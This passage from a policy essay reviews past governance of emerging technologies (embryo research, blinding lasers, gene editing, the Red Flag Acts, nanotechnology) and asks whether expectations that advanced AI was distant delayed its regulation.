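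The 14-day rule therefore hardly restricted scientists for 26 years, and they still obeyed it when it began to limit their work. This is stronger evidence of success than the recombinant DNA case offers. It also suggests that a rule can be easier to agree on when the research it would restrict is still far off. In 1990 no scientist had an experiment under way that the limit would stop. Now that some do, pressure to extend the limit has grown, and in 2024 the licensing authority supported extending it to 28 days, which would need a change in the law.

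Mitochondrial donation tested whether the same system could approve something new. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. This changes what later generations inherit, so it needed Parliament's approval, which came in February 2015 after 17 years of discussion. The authority approved the first clinic in 2017 and considers each patient separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

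Meanwhile, an American doctor had used a similar method for a Jordanian couple. He transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules, and the baby was born in April 2016. British patients waited longer for a treatment with better oversight. The drawback of such caution is that some of them may have become too old to benefit.

Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues (2019), in *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, judge the British system largely successful. They credit its broad principles, case-by-case decisions and non-scientific members with keeping public confidence. They also cite a 2008 finding that Britain published more research on human embryonic stem cells than expected. But scientists in the United States had produced the first such cells five years before British scientists produced theirs, and some researchers blamed the delay on the need to amend the 1990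 Act.

The licensing authority was also less thorough in practice than on paper. In the 2001–02 financial year it visited only 11 of 119 licensed fertility centres, and 5 of the 11 had under-reported their treatments. Most clinics probably followed the rules because they needed a licence and the public's trust, not because they expected to be inspected.

### Lasers that blind

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. A beam that damages a sensor can also burn the retina, so a weapon that permanently blinded soldiers would have needed little further technical development. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts, who considered how soon such weapons might appear and what they would do to people.

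By 1995 the danger was close. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was preparing to produce a rifle-mounted laser. The United States had resisted a ban, but in September the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. On 13 October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban as a protocol to an existing weapons treaty. The army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month.

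The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not cover blindness as a side effect of other military lasers, or weapons that dazzle people temporarily. In February 2023, for example, the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of briefly blinding sailors with a laser, which would not have broken the protocol even if true.

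No army is known to have used lasers widely to blind enemy soldiers. The cancellation of the American weapon, which the army had been about to build, is good evidence that the campaign for a ban had some effect. But armies may have had little use for blinding lasers anyway. Smoke and fog weaken a beam, an ordinary rifle works at similar distances, and commanders did not want their own troops blinded in return.

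Powerful governments and arms companies had an interest in the technology, but armed forces gave up very little under the protocol. Negotiators had defined the ban narrowly, so armed forces kept every laser they valued for other purposes. The timing differs from the embryo case, however. People had discussed blinding lasers for nine years, and governments agreed on a rule only when the weapons were nearly ready. The timing explanation predicts this, although the campaign had also had nine years to win support.

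### Edited babies

In 2012 and 2013, scientists developed CRISPR, a gene-editing method that was cheaper and more precise than earlier ones. Editing an embryo, unlike editing an adult's blood cells, also affects any children the resulting person has, so a mistake could spread to later generations.

In December 2015, scientists from several countries met in Washington at a summit chaired by David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar. The organisers said that laboratory research could continue, but that using edited embryos to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. As at Asilomar, they acted before anyone was known to have used the technique in this way.

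In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent it from passing to a child, so the girls ran the risks of editing for little benefit. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

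The summit's statement was not binding. Chinese regulations from 2003 already prohibited the procedure, but the penalties were weak. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) calls the births a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew of the project and did not stop it. The scientific consensus had also become less clear. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited its report in his defence.

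Vermeer argues that restraint worked in 1974 because a small group of researchers was discussing a narrow technical question about safety, and failed in 2018 because genome editing raised ethical disputes among many more people and attracted more commercial interest. This is partly persuasive, but commercial interest does not explain the first births from edited embryos very well. Few fertility clinics were trying to sell embryo editing in 2018, and most scientists gave up nothing by avoiding a procedure they considered unsafe.

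A better explanation is that many more people could now break the agreement. Somebody with a fertility laboratory and ordinary training could attempt the procedure, and a single success would make them famous. The earlier system had a similar weakness. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist at UCLA, tried an experimental gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy while UCLA was refusing permission. The NIH cut his funding. The threat of losing grants deters scientists who depend on them, but it does not stop someone with private money or access to a hospital abroad.

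The failure was only partial. No further births of edited babies had been confirmed by the end of 2025. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed prison sentences of up to seven years for implanting edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the procedure. Some of these bans long predated CRISPR, and they may have prevented other attempts. But scientists could not agree on a worldwide moratorium after 2018, and in 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to develop embryo editing. If they succeed, the commercial pressure that Vermeer describes will be much stronger than it was for the first births.

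### Did these rules succeed only because they were cheap?

| Case | Before wide use or harm? | Bound those it had to bind? | Changed what happened? | Cost of restraint at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly, through funding | Yes, but probably prevented little harm | Some months' research |
| 14-day limit | Yes | Yes in Britain, and many scientists elsewhere | Yes, from 2016 | Almost none until 2016 |
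| Mitochondrial donation | Yes | Yes in Britain | Yes, with slower and safer access | Years of waiting for patients |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Most military powers | Probably | A few planned weapons |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes | No | Partly | Little for most scientists |

People accepted these rules partly because they had little to give up, but that does not explain why they obeyed them. Most scientists gave up as little by avoiding embryo editing as they did by following the 14-day limit, yet one of them edited embryos anyway. Britain backed its rule with a licensing authority and criminal penalties from the start, while China introduced its strongest penalties after the edited babies were born.

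Governments had controls on encryption before a commercial market for it existed, but could not maintain them once that market grew. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and until the 1970s governments were almost the only users of its strong forms. Vermeer writes that around 1979 American academics accepted that security agencies had a legitimate interest in some of their research. The American government also classified encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Then banks, hospitals and online shops began to need encryption, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. By about 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

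### Which risks do governments manage well?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson looks for a pattern in about forty years of experience. He asks whether officials knew enough about a risk to choose a response and had enough legal, political and practical power to carry it out. He describes three kinds of risk that governments have usually managed well and three that they have managed badly.

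| Kind of risk | Examples | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| **Managed well** | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Pollution from new vehicles and factories | Officials can predict the effects of known substances |
| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Few, skilled operators; hardly anyone opposes strict safety |
| Extreme risks from research itself | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Funders can stop the work, and researchers know one another |
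| **Managed badly** | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, CFCs, acid rain | The science is unsettled, and industries already depend on the product |
| Harm that depends on how people behave | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Effects are hard to predict, and controls restrict personal freedom |
| Loosely defined technologies | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | One name covers many different activities and risks |

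Regulators can sometimes manage a risk well without acting early. Parson accepts that they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to control emissions, but he counts car regulation as a success because the controls eventually caught up. Acting late works only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

Parson's judgement of nuclear power relies on a comparison between the 1986 Chernobyl accident and American coal power. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause roughly 4,000 further deaths from cancer, by the estimate he uses. Pollution from American coal power killed about 13,200 people in 2010. Parson writes that the United States could replace its coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors, suffer up to three such disasters a year and still save thousands of lives. On the 2010 figure, the saving would be only about 1,100 lives, because three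 disasters would cause about 12,100 deaths. On the 2004 figure of 23,600 coal deaths, it would be thousands. Coal causes more deaths on either figure, but the comparison ignores the land that people would have to abandon after each nuclear disaster.

Parson's most useful finding for explaining delay is that a newly discovered way of causing harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. When chemists first linked CFCs to ozone loss, for example, other scientists had sincere doubts, and the companies that sold the gases had a reason to encourage those doubts. Existing laws may also not cover a newly discovered harm. Blinding lasers, by contrast, were a new weapon, but doctors already understood how a laser burns the retina, so negotiators did not have to argue about whether the harm was real.

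This is a rival to the timing explanation, because it predicts that doubt and established interests will delay regulation even if everyone expects the harm soon. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because estimates of timing are also least reliable when scientists have only just discovered how the harm occurs.

Not all the cases fit. American agencies banned most CFC spray cans within four years of the discovery, because substitutes were cheap. Climate change had one of the longest delays, although scientists had known for more than a century how carbon dioxide traps heat. Parson treats it as an exception and blames a controversy that opponents of regulation manufactured. Synthetic DNA does not fit well either. Its main danger is ordinary infection, yet the United States took almost 21 years to tie federal funding to checks on DNA orders. Parson could put it among the loosely defined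 technologies, but this shows how easily a case can move from one group to another after its outcome is known. He says that the groups overlap, do not cover every case and are not a taxonomy.

### Good management or good luck?

Parson's warning that some successes may have been luck applies especially to research that might have caused a catastrophe. Before physicists switched on powerful new colliders, a few experts worried that the collisions could start a process that destroyed the Earth, while others thought this was impossible. The physicists assessed the risk and went ahead, and no catastrophe followed. They may have assessed it well, or the assessment may have been little more than a formality before they took a chance.

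A good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was small if people took it only a few times. If two projects each carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, both would still end safely 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Luck is a much weaker explanation for the safety record of recombinant DNA, because scientists have repeated the experiments so often. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, three million experiments would all end safely only about 5% of the time. But scientists did many of the actual experiments under precautions, at least in the early years, and avoided the most dangerous ones. The record therefore supports the decision to relax the rules for ordinary experiments, but it does not show that the 1974 pause was unnecessary for riskier ones.

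### RAND's comparisons

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two comparisons of past oversight. In one, for the British research charity Wellcome, Gunashekar and colleagues examined ten cases, including recombinant DNA, mobile phone standards and a Danish medical database. They concluded that oversight should balance benefits and risks, suit its context, start early enough, anticipate different futures, adapt, involve those affected, communicate clearly and engage the public.

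This advice is hard to test because it is hard to disagree with. The researchers collected suggestions from experts, searched online and chose the final ten cases with Wellcome. They included some failures, but the cases are too few and too different to show which of the eight qualities led to success. The researchers point out that the qualities can conflict, since an agency that consults widely may be unable to act quickly.

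Their evidence of success is sometimes thin. They treat the absence of American legislation on recombinant DNA as a sign that the NIH's committee was effective, but Congress may have lost interest as fears faded, or scientists may have lobbied successfully against the bills. The committee also had a serious failure in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial. Investigators found that the Food and Drug Administration had approved a change to the treatment without telling the committee, and that researchers had not told the committee about harmful reactions in several earlier trials.

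Both RAND studies also contain wrong dates, which matter when the question is whether the rules or the harm came first. Gunashekar and colleagues date the NIH committee to 1973 and say that scientists agreed on the moratorium at the 1975 conference. Johnson's account, written for Congress in 1982, dates the committee to October 1974, and the call for a moratorium had already appeared in July 1974. Vermeer dates the first American guidelines to 1975, a year too early.

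Vermeer compared four technologies: nuclear weapons and power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that rules last when the people involved keep agreeing on the rules' purpose, and that physical things are easier to control than information. For example, inspectors can count nuclear material, but the American government could not stop people from copying encryption software. This fits the cases here fairly well, since embryos and laser weapons are physical objects. However, the embryos edited in Shenzhen were physical too, and nobody inspected that work in time.

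His nuclear case also shows why forecasts are difficult to judge after governments have acted on them. President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 1968, governments agreed on a treaty to limit their spread. Only ten countries have ever built or acquired such weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger, or his warning may have helped persuade governments to prevent it.

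## What has it cost to regulate too early?

The 14-day limit on embryo research and the ban on blinding lasers did little damage because hardly anyone had to stop doing something they valued. An early rule can do much more damage if the harm it was meant to prevent never arrives, arrives much later than expected or takes a different form. According to the Collingridge dilemma, an early rule is also more likely to restrict the wrong thing. The mistake can then go unnoticed because nobody gains experience with a product they are not allowed to use. The people who would have benefited do not know what they are missing, so they do not campaign for repeal.

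### How many alarms were false?

For the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of late lessons, the editors asked industry for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms.

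A case counted as genuine only if regulators had imposed some measure against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The evidence came from reviews by international bodies where possible, then from national reviews, then from scientific journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
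| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody had regulated | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks included ozone depletion and global warming, which critics of regulation had listed as scares.

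In two of the four genuine false alarms, the government acted on a mistaken forecast that serious harm was near. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease to return and destroy much of the crop, but the disease came back in a milder form. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Government scientists expected an epidemic the following winter, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme that December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, had been reported.

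The decision to vaccinate against swine flu was wrong in hindsight, but it may have been reasonable when it was made. The programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits. The 1968 flu pandemic killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, or $1.95 billion, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 12% (225 ÷ 1,950), even without counting the lives saved. Ford's advisers had reason to think the chance was higher, because they knew of no earlier new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic.

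The other two false alarms concerned food. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it did not do so in people. Irradiating food kills bacteria, but for years after the late 1960s the FDA held back approvals because of animal studies that later research did not support.

### Does the study prove that false alarms are rare?

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said it treated, for example, regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Such loose criteria could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

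Some of their verdicts look doubtful. They count the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. But they also mistakenly understate some risks. They list mad cow disease as unsettled, although by 2013 its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 came from a few works by authors who thought society overreacted to risks, so the figure of 4 in 88 measures how often those authors were right. Hansen and Tickner would have missed any unnecessary rule that nobody complained about. To estimate how often early rules prove unnecessary, somebody would have to list every precautionary rule from some period and check them all.

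The share of false alarms also depends on how the unsettled cases turn out. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If half of the 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, and regulators had restricted all 16, the share would be 20 in 64, or nearly a third. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. They show convincingly that critics exaggerate, but they did not count the ignored warnings in the same way, so the comparison is a guess.

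In some cases, it may never be clear whether early action was needed. The European Environment Agency considered the millennium bug as a possible false alarm for future study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Unusually, everyone knew when the harm would arrive. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures. But those countries used software that foreign companies had already repaired, so the comparison cannot show whether the alarm was false or the repairs worked.

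### Britain's Red Flag Acts

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act, is the usual example of a law that stifled a new technology. Parliament wrote it for traction engines, steam engines of up to 14 tons that hauled heavy loads and worked farm machinery. A law of 1861 had let the government ban these engines from an area's roads during the day if local people objected. Under some of these bans, according to Agnew, a ploughing engine could not travel by road from one field to the next in daylight. Parliament passed the 1865 Act after opponents of the bans campaigned for a change.

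The Act limited engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and help horses past. The harm was already present. In the Commons debate, members spoke of fatal accidents and of engines nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an American law review article. One member objected that slow engines would obstruct other traffic more than fast ones would.

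Parliament therefore did not regulate traction engines too early, but it accidentally regulated cars too early because the Act covered every road vehicle propelled by steam "or any other than Animal Power". The light petrol cars that arrived from Germany and France in the 1890s were subject to the same rules as a 14-ton engine.

Few if any early motorists had to follow a man with a full-sized red flag, despite the popular story. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, as Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) explains, seven years before Karl Benz built his first successful car. Somebody still had to walk ahead, though now only 20 yards ahead, and local authorities could still require a flag. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says that Henry Hewetson, who sold Benz engines in England, had his young son carry an inch of red ribbon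 tied to a pencil.

The remaining rules hindered motorists. In January 1896 a constable in Kent stopped a Benz that had passed his cottage at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. The owner had to pay more than £4 in fines and costs. That November, a new law freed light vehicles from the old rules and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

### How much did the Acts slow the car?

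At least one inventor, Edward Butler, blamed the law when he abandoned the petrol-driven tricycle he had built in the 1880s. He wrote in 1890 that the authorities "do not countenance its use on the roads", according to Motorcycle Timeline's *1890-1899*. Autocar estimates that by 1895 Britain had perhaps six cars and no manufacturer of its own.

Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, argues that the law "markedly reduced" the incentive to invent in Britain until 1896. He reasons that entrepreneurs rarely plan for a market the law has closed unless they can already see customers waiting, and by then foreign firms are ahead. Even the limit of 14 miles an hour soon fell far behind the technology, since the average speed in French road races rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900.

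Other historians think the Acts mattered little. Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to work on petrol. Its large engineering firms also mostly stayed out of the car business. Germany invented the petrol car and had no similar national law, yet only 94 firms began making cars there between 1895 and 1904, compared with 334 in Britain and 322 in France. These figures do not show how many cars each country made, but they suggest that British firms entered the industry quickly once the law changed.

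The Acts probably delayed the British car by several years, not the three decades between 1865 and 1896, because for most of that time nobody was selling a practical petrol car. Traction engines stayed in use under the rules, and perhaps 8,000 of them were hauling threshing machines around the country in the 1890s. It is harder to know whether lighter steam vehicles would have appeared in the 1870s without the law.

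Historians have also blamed Britain's slow start in electricity on the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which made long-term investment less attractive by letting local authorities buy out private suppliers after 21 years. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) finds that the Act did inhibit investment, "with important exceptions", but that a business failure did more damage. In August 1882 the directors of the leading company, Anglo-American Brush, paid out its cash reserves to shareholders and themselves, and within months they were asking shareholders for more money. The share price collapsed, and investors were wary of electrical engineering for years. Critics can therefore wrongly blame an early rule for an industry's slow growth.

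### Nanotechnology

The harm people first feared from nanotechnology was different from the one they later had to deal with. Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices with parts less than about 100 billionths of a metre across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could assemble objects from individual molecules, including copies of themselves. He warned that these machines might multiply out of control and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

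The fear of machines that could copy themselves spread widely in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine. He thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within 20 years and called on scientists to give up research on self-copying technologies. More than 26 years later, nobody has built such a machine.

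Congress funded nanotechnology and did not ban any of it. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, mostly for ordinary research. It also required work on the ethical, legal, environmental and social effects, and a study of self-replicating machines by the National Research Council. The council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what manufacturing of this kind could eventually do. Two university centres for the study of nanotechnology in society received about $11 million between them for their first five years, or 0.3% of the amount in the Act, so even if all this work had been useless, the mistake would have cost little.

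Most of the nanotechnology products that arrived used very small particles. Manufacturers put titanium dioxide in sunscreen, silver in socks to kill bacteria and carbon nanotubes in plastics to strengthen them. The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna use tiny particles of fat to carry genetic instructions into cells. The main safety concern was inflammation similar to that caused by asbestos, a more familiar danger than grey goo. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused such inflammation in mice.

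A ban on self-replicating machines in 2000 would have done almost no harm, but it would not have protected workers from nanotube dust. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, came closer to addressing the real hazard when it called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. But the moratorium would have covered harmless particles too, and if it had lasted, it might have held back the ones used in vaccines. American regulators instead adapted existing laws and added guidance and voluntary programmes. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the country's usual approach to new technologies.

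### Why the losses from early rules are hard to count

The loss from regulating too early is harder to measure than the harm from regulating too late, when doctors can count the patients and courts can award damages, because it consists of things that did not happen. Butler is unusual because he wrote down what he had given up and why.

Food irradiation shows how rough estimates of the cost of regulating too early are. Hansen and Tickner cite a calculation that irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, or up to $1 billion over 20 years. But shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, so regulators caused only part of the loss. Nobody who caught food poisoning from chicken in 1975 could know whether irradiation would have prevented it.

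A regulator is likely to hear too much about the cost of restricting an old technology and too little about the cost of restricting a new one. Established industries have a strong incentive to publicise the costs of regulation. American oil companies, for example, publicised studies that counted the costs of climate policy and left out the benefits. When a technology is new, governments overlook the losses of companies that do not exist yet and of customers who have never seen the product.

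Regulation that comes too early can also last for years. Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, but their own cases only weakly support this. Officials ended the swine flu programme within a year because any epidemic would have appeared that winter. The warning on saccharin stayed for 23 years, and a law written for traction engines restricted cars until 1896.

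The harm from regulating too late is often harder to undo than the harm from regulating too early, because deaths can't be reversed. Parliament could repeal its rules on cars, and British firms entered the business in large numbers within a decade. But delaying a medicine or vaccine also leads to deaths. Which error is worse therefore depends on the technology's potential benefits as well as the harm it might cause.

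### Rules that limit both errors

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule even when nobody is campaigning against it. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin. Congress suspended the ban for 18 months so that scientists could study the question, and required a warning on products containing it. It then extended the suspension repeatedly and removed the warning requirement in 2000. People could keep using saccharin throughout, so the false alarm did much less harm than a permanent ban would have. But as the repeated extensions show, a legislature can renew a measure without settling the question behind it.

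Having companies report what they make and sell costs less than restricting their products, and regulators can require it without knowing which product will prove harmful. Reporting usually has to be compulsory to work. In 2008 the EPA asked companies to report their nanoscale materials voluntarily. A year later it estimated that about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale had gone unreported. The agency made reporting compulsory in 2017, more than 13 years after the nanotechnology act.

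A rule should also depend on what makes the technology dangerous. If Parliament had applied the 1865 Act only to vehicles above a certain weight, light cars would have escaped it from the start. But fixed numbers can go out of date. California's bill on advanced AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered new models that took more than a set amount of computing and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* points out that officials could have changed the computing figure from 2027, but not the dollar figure. As computing became cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen outside the law.

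Governments can also prepare a response and hold it until a measured event occurs. In March 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have avoided the injuries and most of the lawsuits. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues reportedly rejected the idea during a break in the meeting because the vaccine would take too long to distribute. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began.

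A trigger works only if the government can respond faster than the harm grows. The adviser's plan would have been safer if officials had also sent the vaccine to the states and trained staff in advance, and held off only on the injections until an outbreak. The same approach would have suited CFCs. A government could have funded research on substitutes in the 1970s and waited for clearer evidence before banning CFCs. If the warning had then proved false, the government would have lost the research money, but refrigerators could have kept using CFCs.

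## Did the belief that advanced AI was far off delay its regulation?

In October 2016 the Obama administration published a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that said general AI, a system at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental work, was decades away. It advised the government to give fears about such systems little weight for the time being. The belief that advanced AI was far off is a good explanation for that advice, but a weaker one for later decisions. The European Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 draft AI law, apparently because it had not seen how important they would become. Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models, although an expert told senators in 2023 that human-level AI might be only a few years away.

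### What AI researchers expected

In the best-known surveys, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences estimate when machines will be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without serious disruption. They estimate when this will be possible, not when anyone will do it. They answer a separate question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw an even chance.

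| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | – |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The earliest figure is from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They set an easier standard by asking only about most professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 responses to the 2016 survey, from about a fifth of the researchers invited. The 2019 figure is from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), whose survey question covered "every or almost every task". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

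The date by which AI was expected to be able to do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT during that time. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, partly because time had passed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a larger shift in the median on the forecasting website Metaculus, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

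These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question, so an official who wanted a distant date could easily have found one. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet respondents expected machines to reach the second milestone about 70 years after the first. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected human-level AI in 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for given years expected it in 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must choose how to turn each person's answers into a curve and how to combine the curves.

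Forecasts from 2026 still differ by more than a decade. In January Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, though it might take much longer. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

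The longest estimates come from a panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' answers imply that the probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

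Recent forecasting errors have mostly made AI look further off than it was. An earlier version of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but it needed only three. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. For 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

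### The White House's advice in 2016

In October 2016, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its covering letter calls machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council's technology committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

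President Obama linked distance and delay even more directly in an interview with *Wired*. He suggested watching for signs of general intelligence. If it came over "three decades, five decades", he said, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, reprints the remark in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The remark passes the first two tests, belief and reason, about as clearly as any official's statement in the other cases.

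The committee also argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. These were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to pay for research on the longer-term ones. But this argument also depends on the harm being far off, since research is enough only if there is time to finish it.

Several outside experts had encouraged this view. The White House received 161 responses to its request for information. One, from a group of AI specialists in the Association for Computing Machinery, described superintelligence as "decades away" and perhaps impossible. Those who took the danger more seriously mainly wanted research. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow asked for public funding, and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics. MIRI called the final report "very promising", but the computer scientist Bill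 Hibbard argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the administration's low expectations had led to weak recommendations on transparency. Even the people most worried about general AI were mostly not asking for binding limits, so the forecast did not defeat a serious proposal for them.

The belief could explain at most six years of delay, from this 2016 report to the release of ChatGPT, and a law passed in those years might have done little. The European Union's strictest rules now apply to models trained with about thirty times the computing used for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that impressed researchers in 2020. A limit set in 2016 would have cost companies almost nothing, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, but legislators would have had to guess what to limit. One milestone that researchers suggested to the White House was a robot that could do all routine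 housework as well as a person. A government waiting for that robot would have missed the advances in language and mathematics that came first.

### The gap in Europe's draft law

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as choosing job applicants. It contained no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose because companies can adapt them to thousands of tasks.

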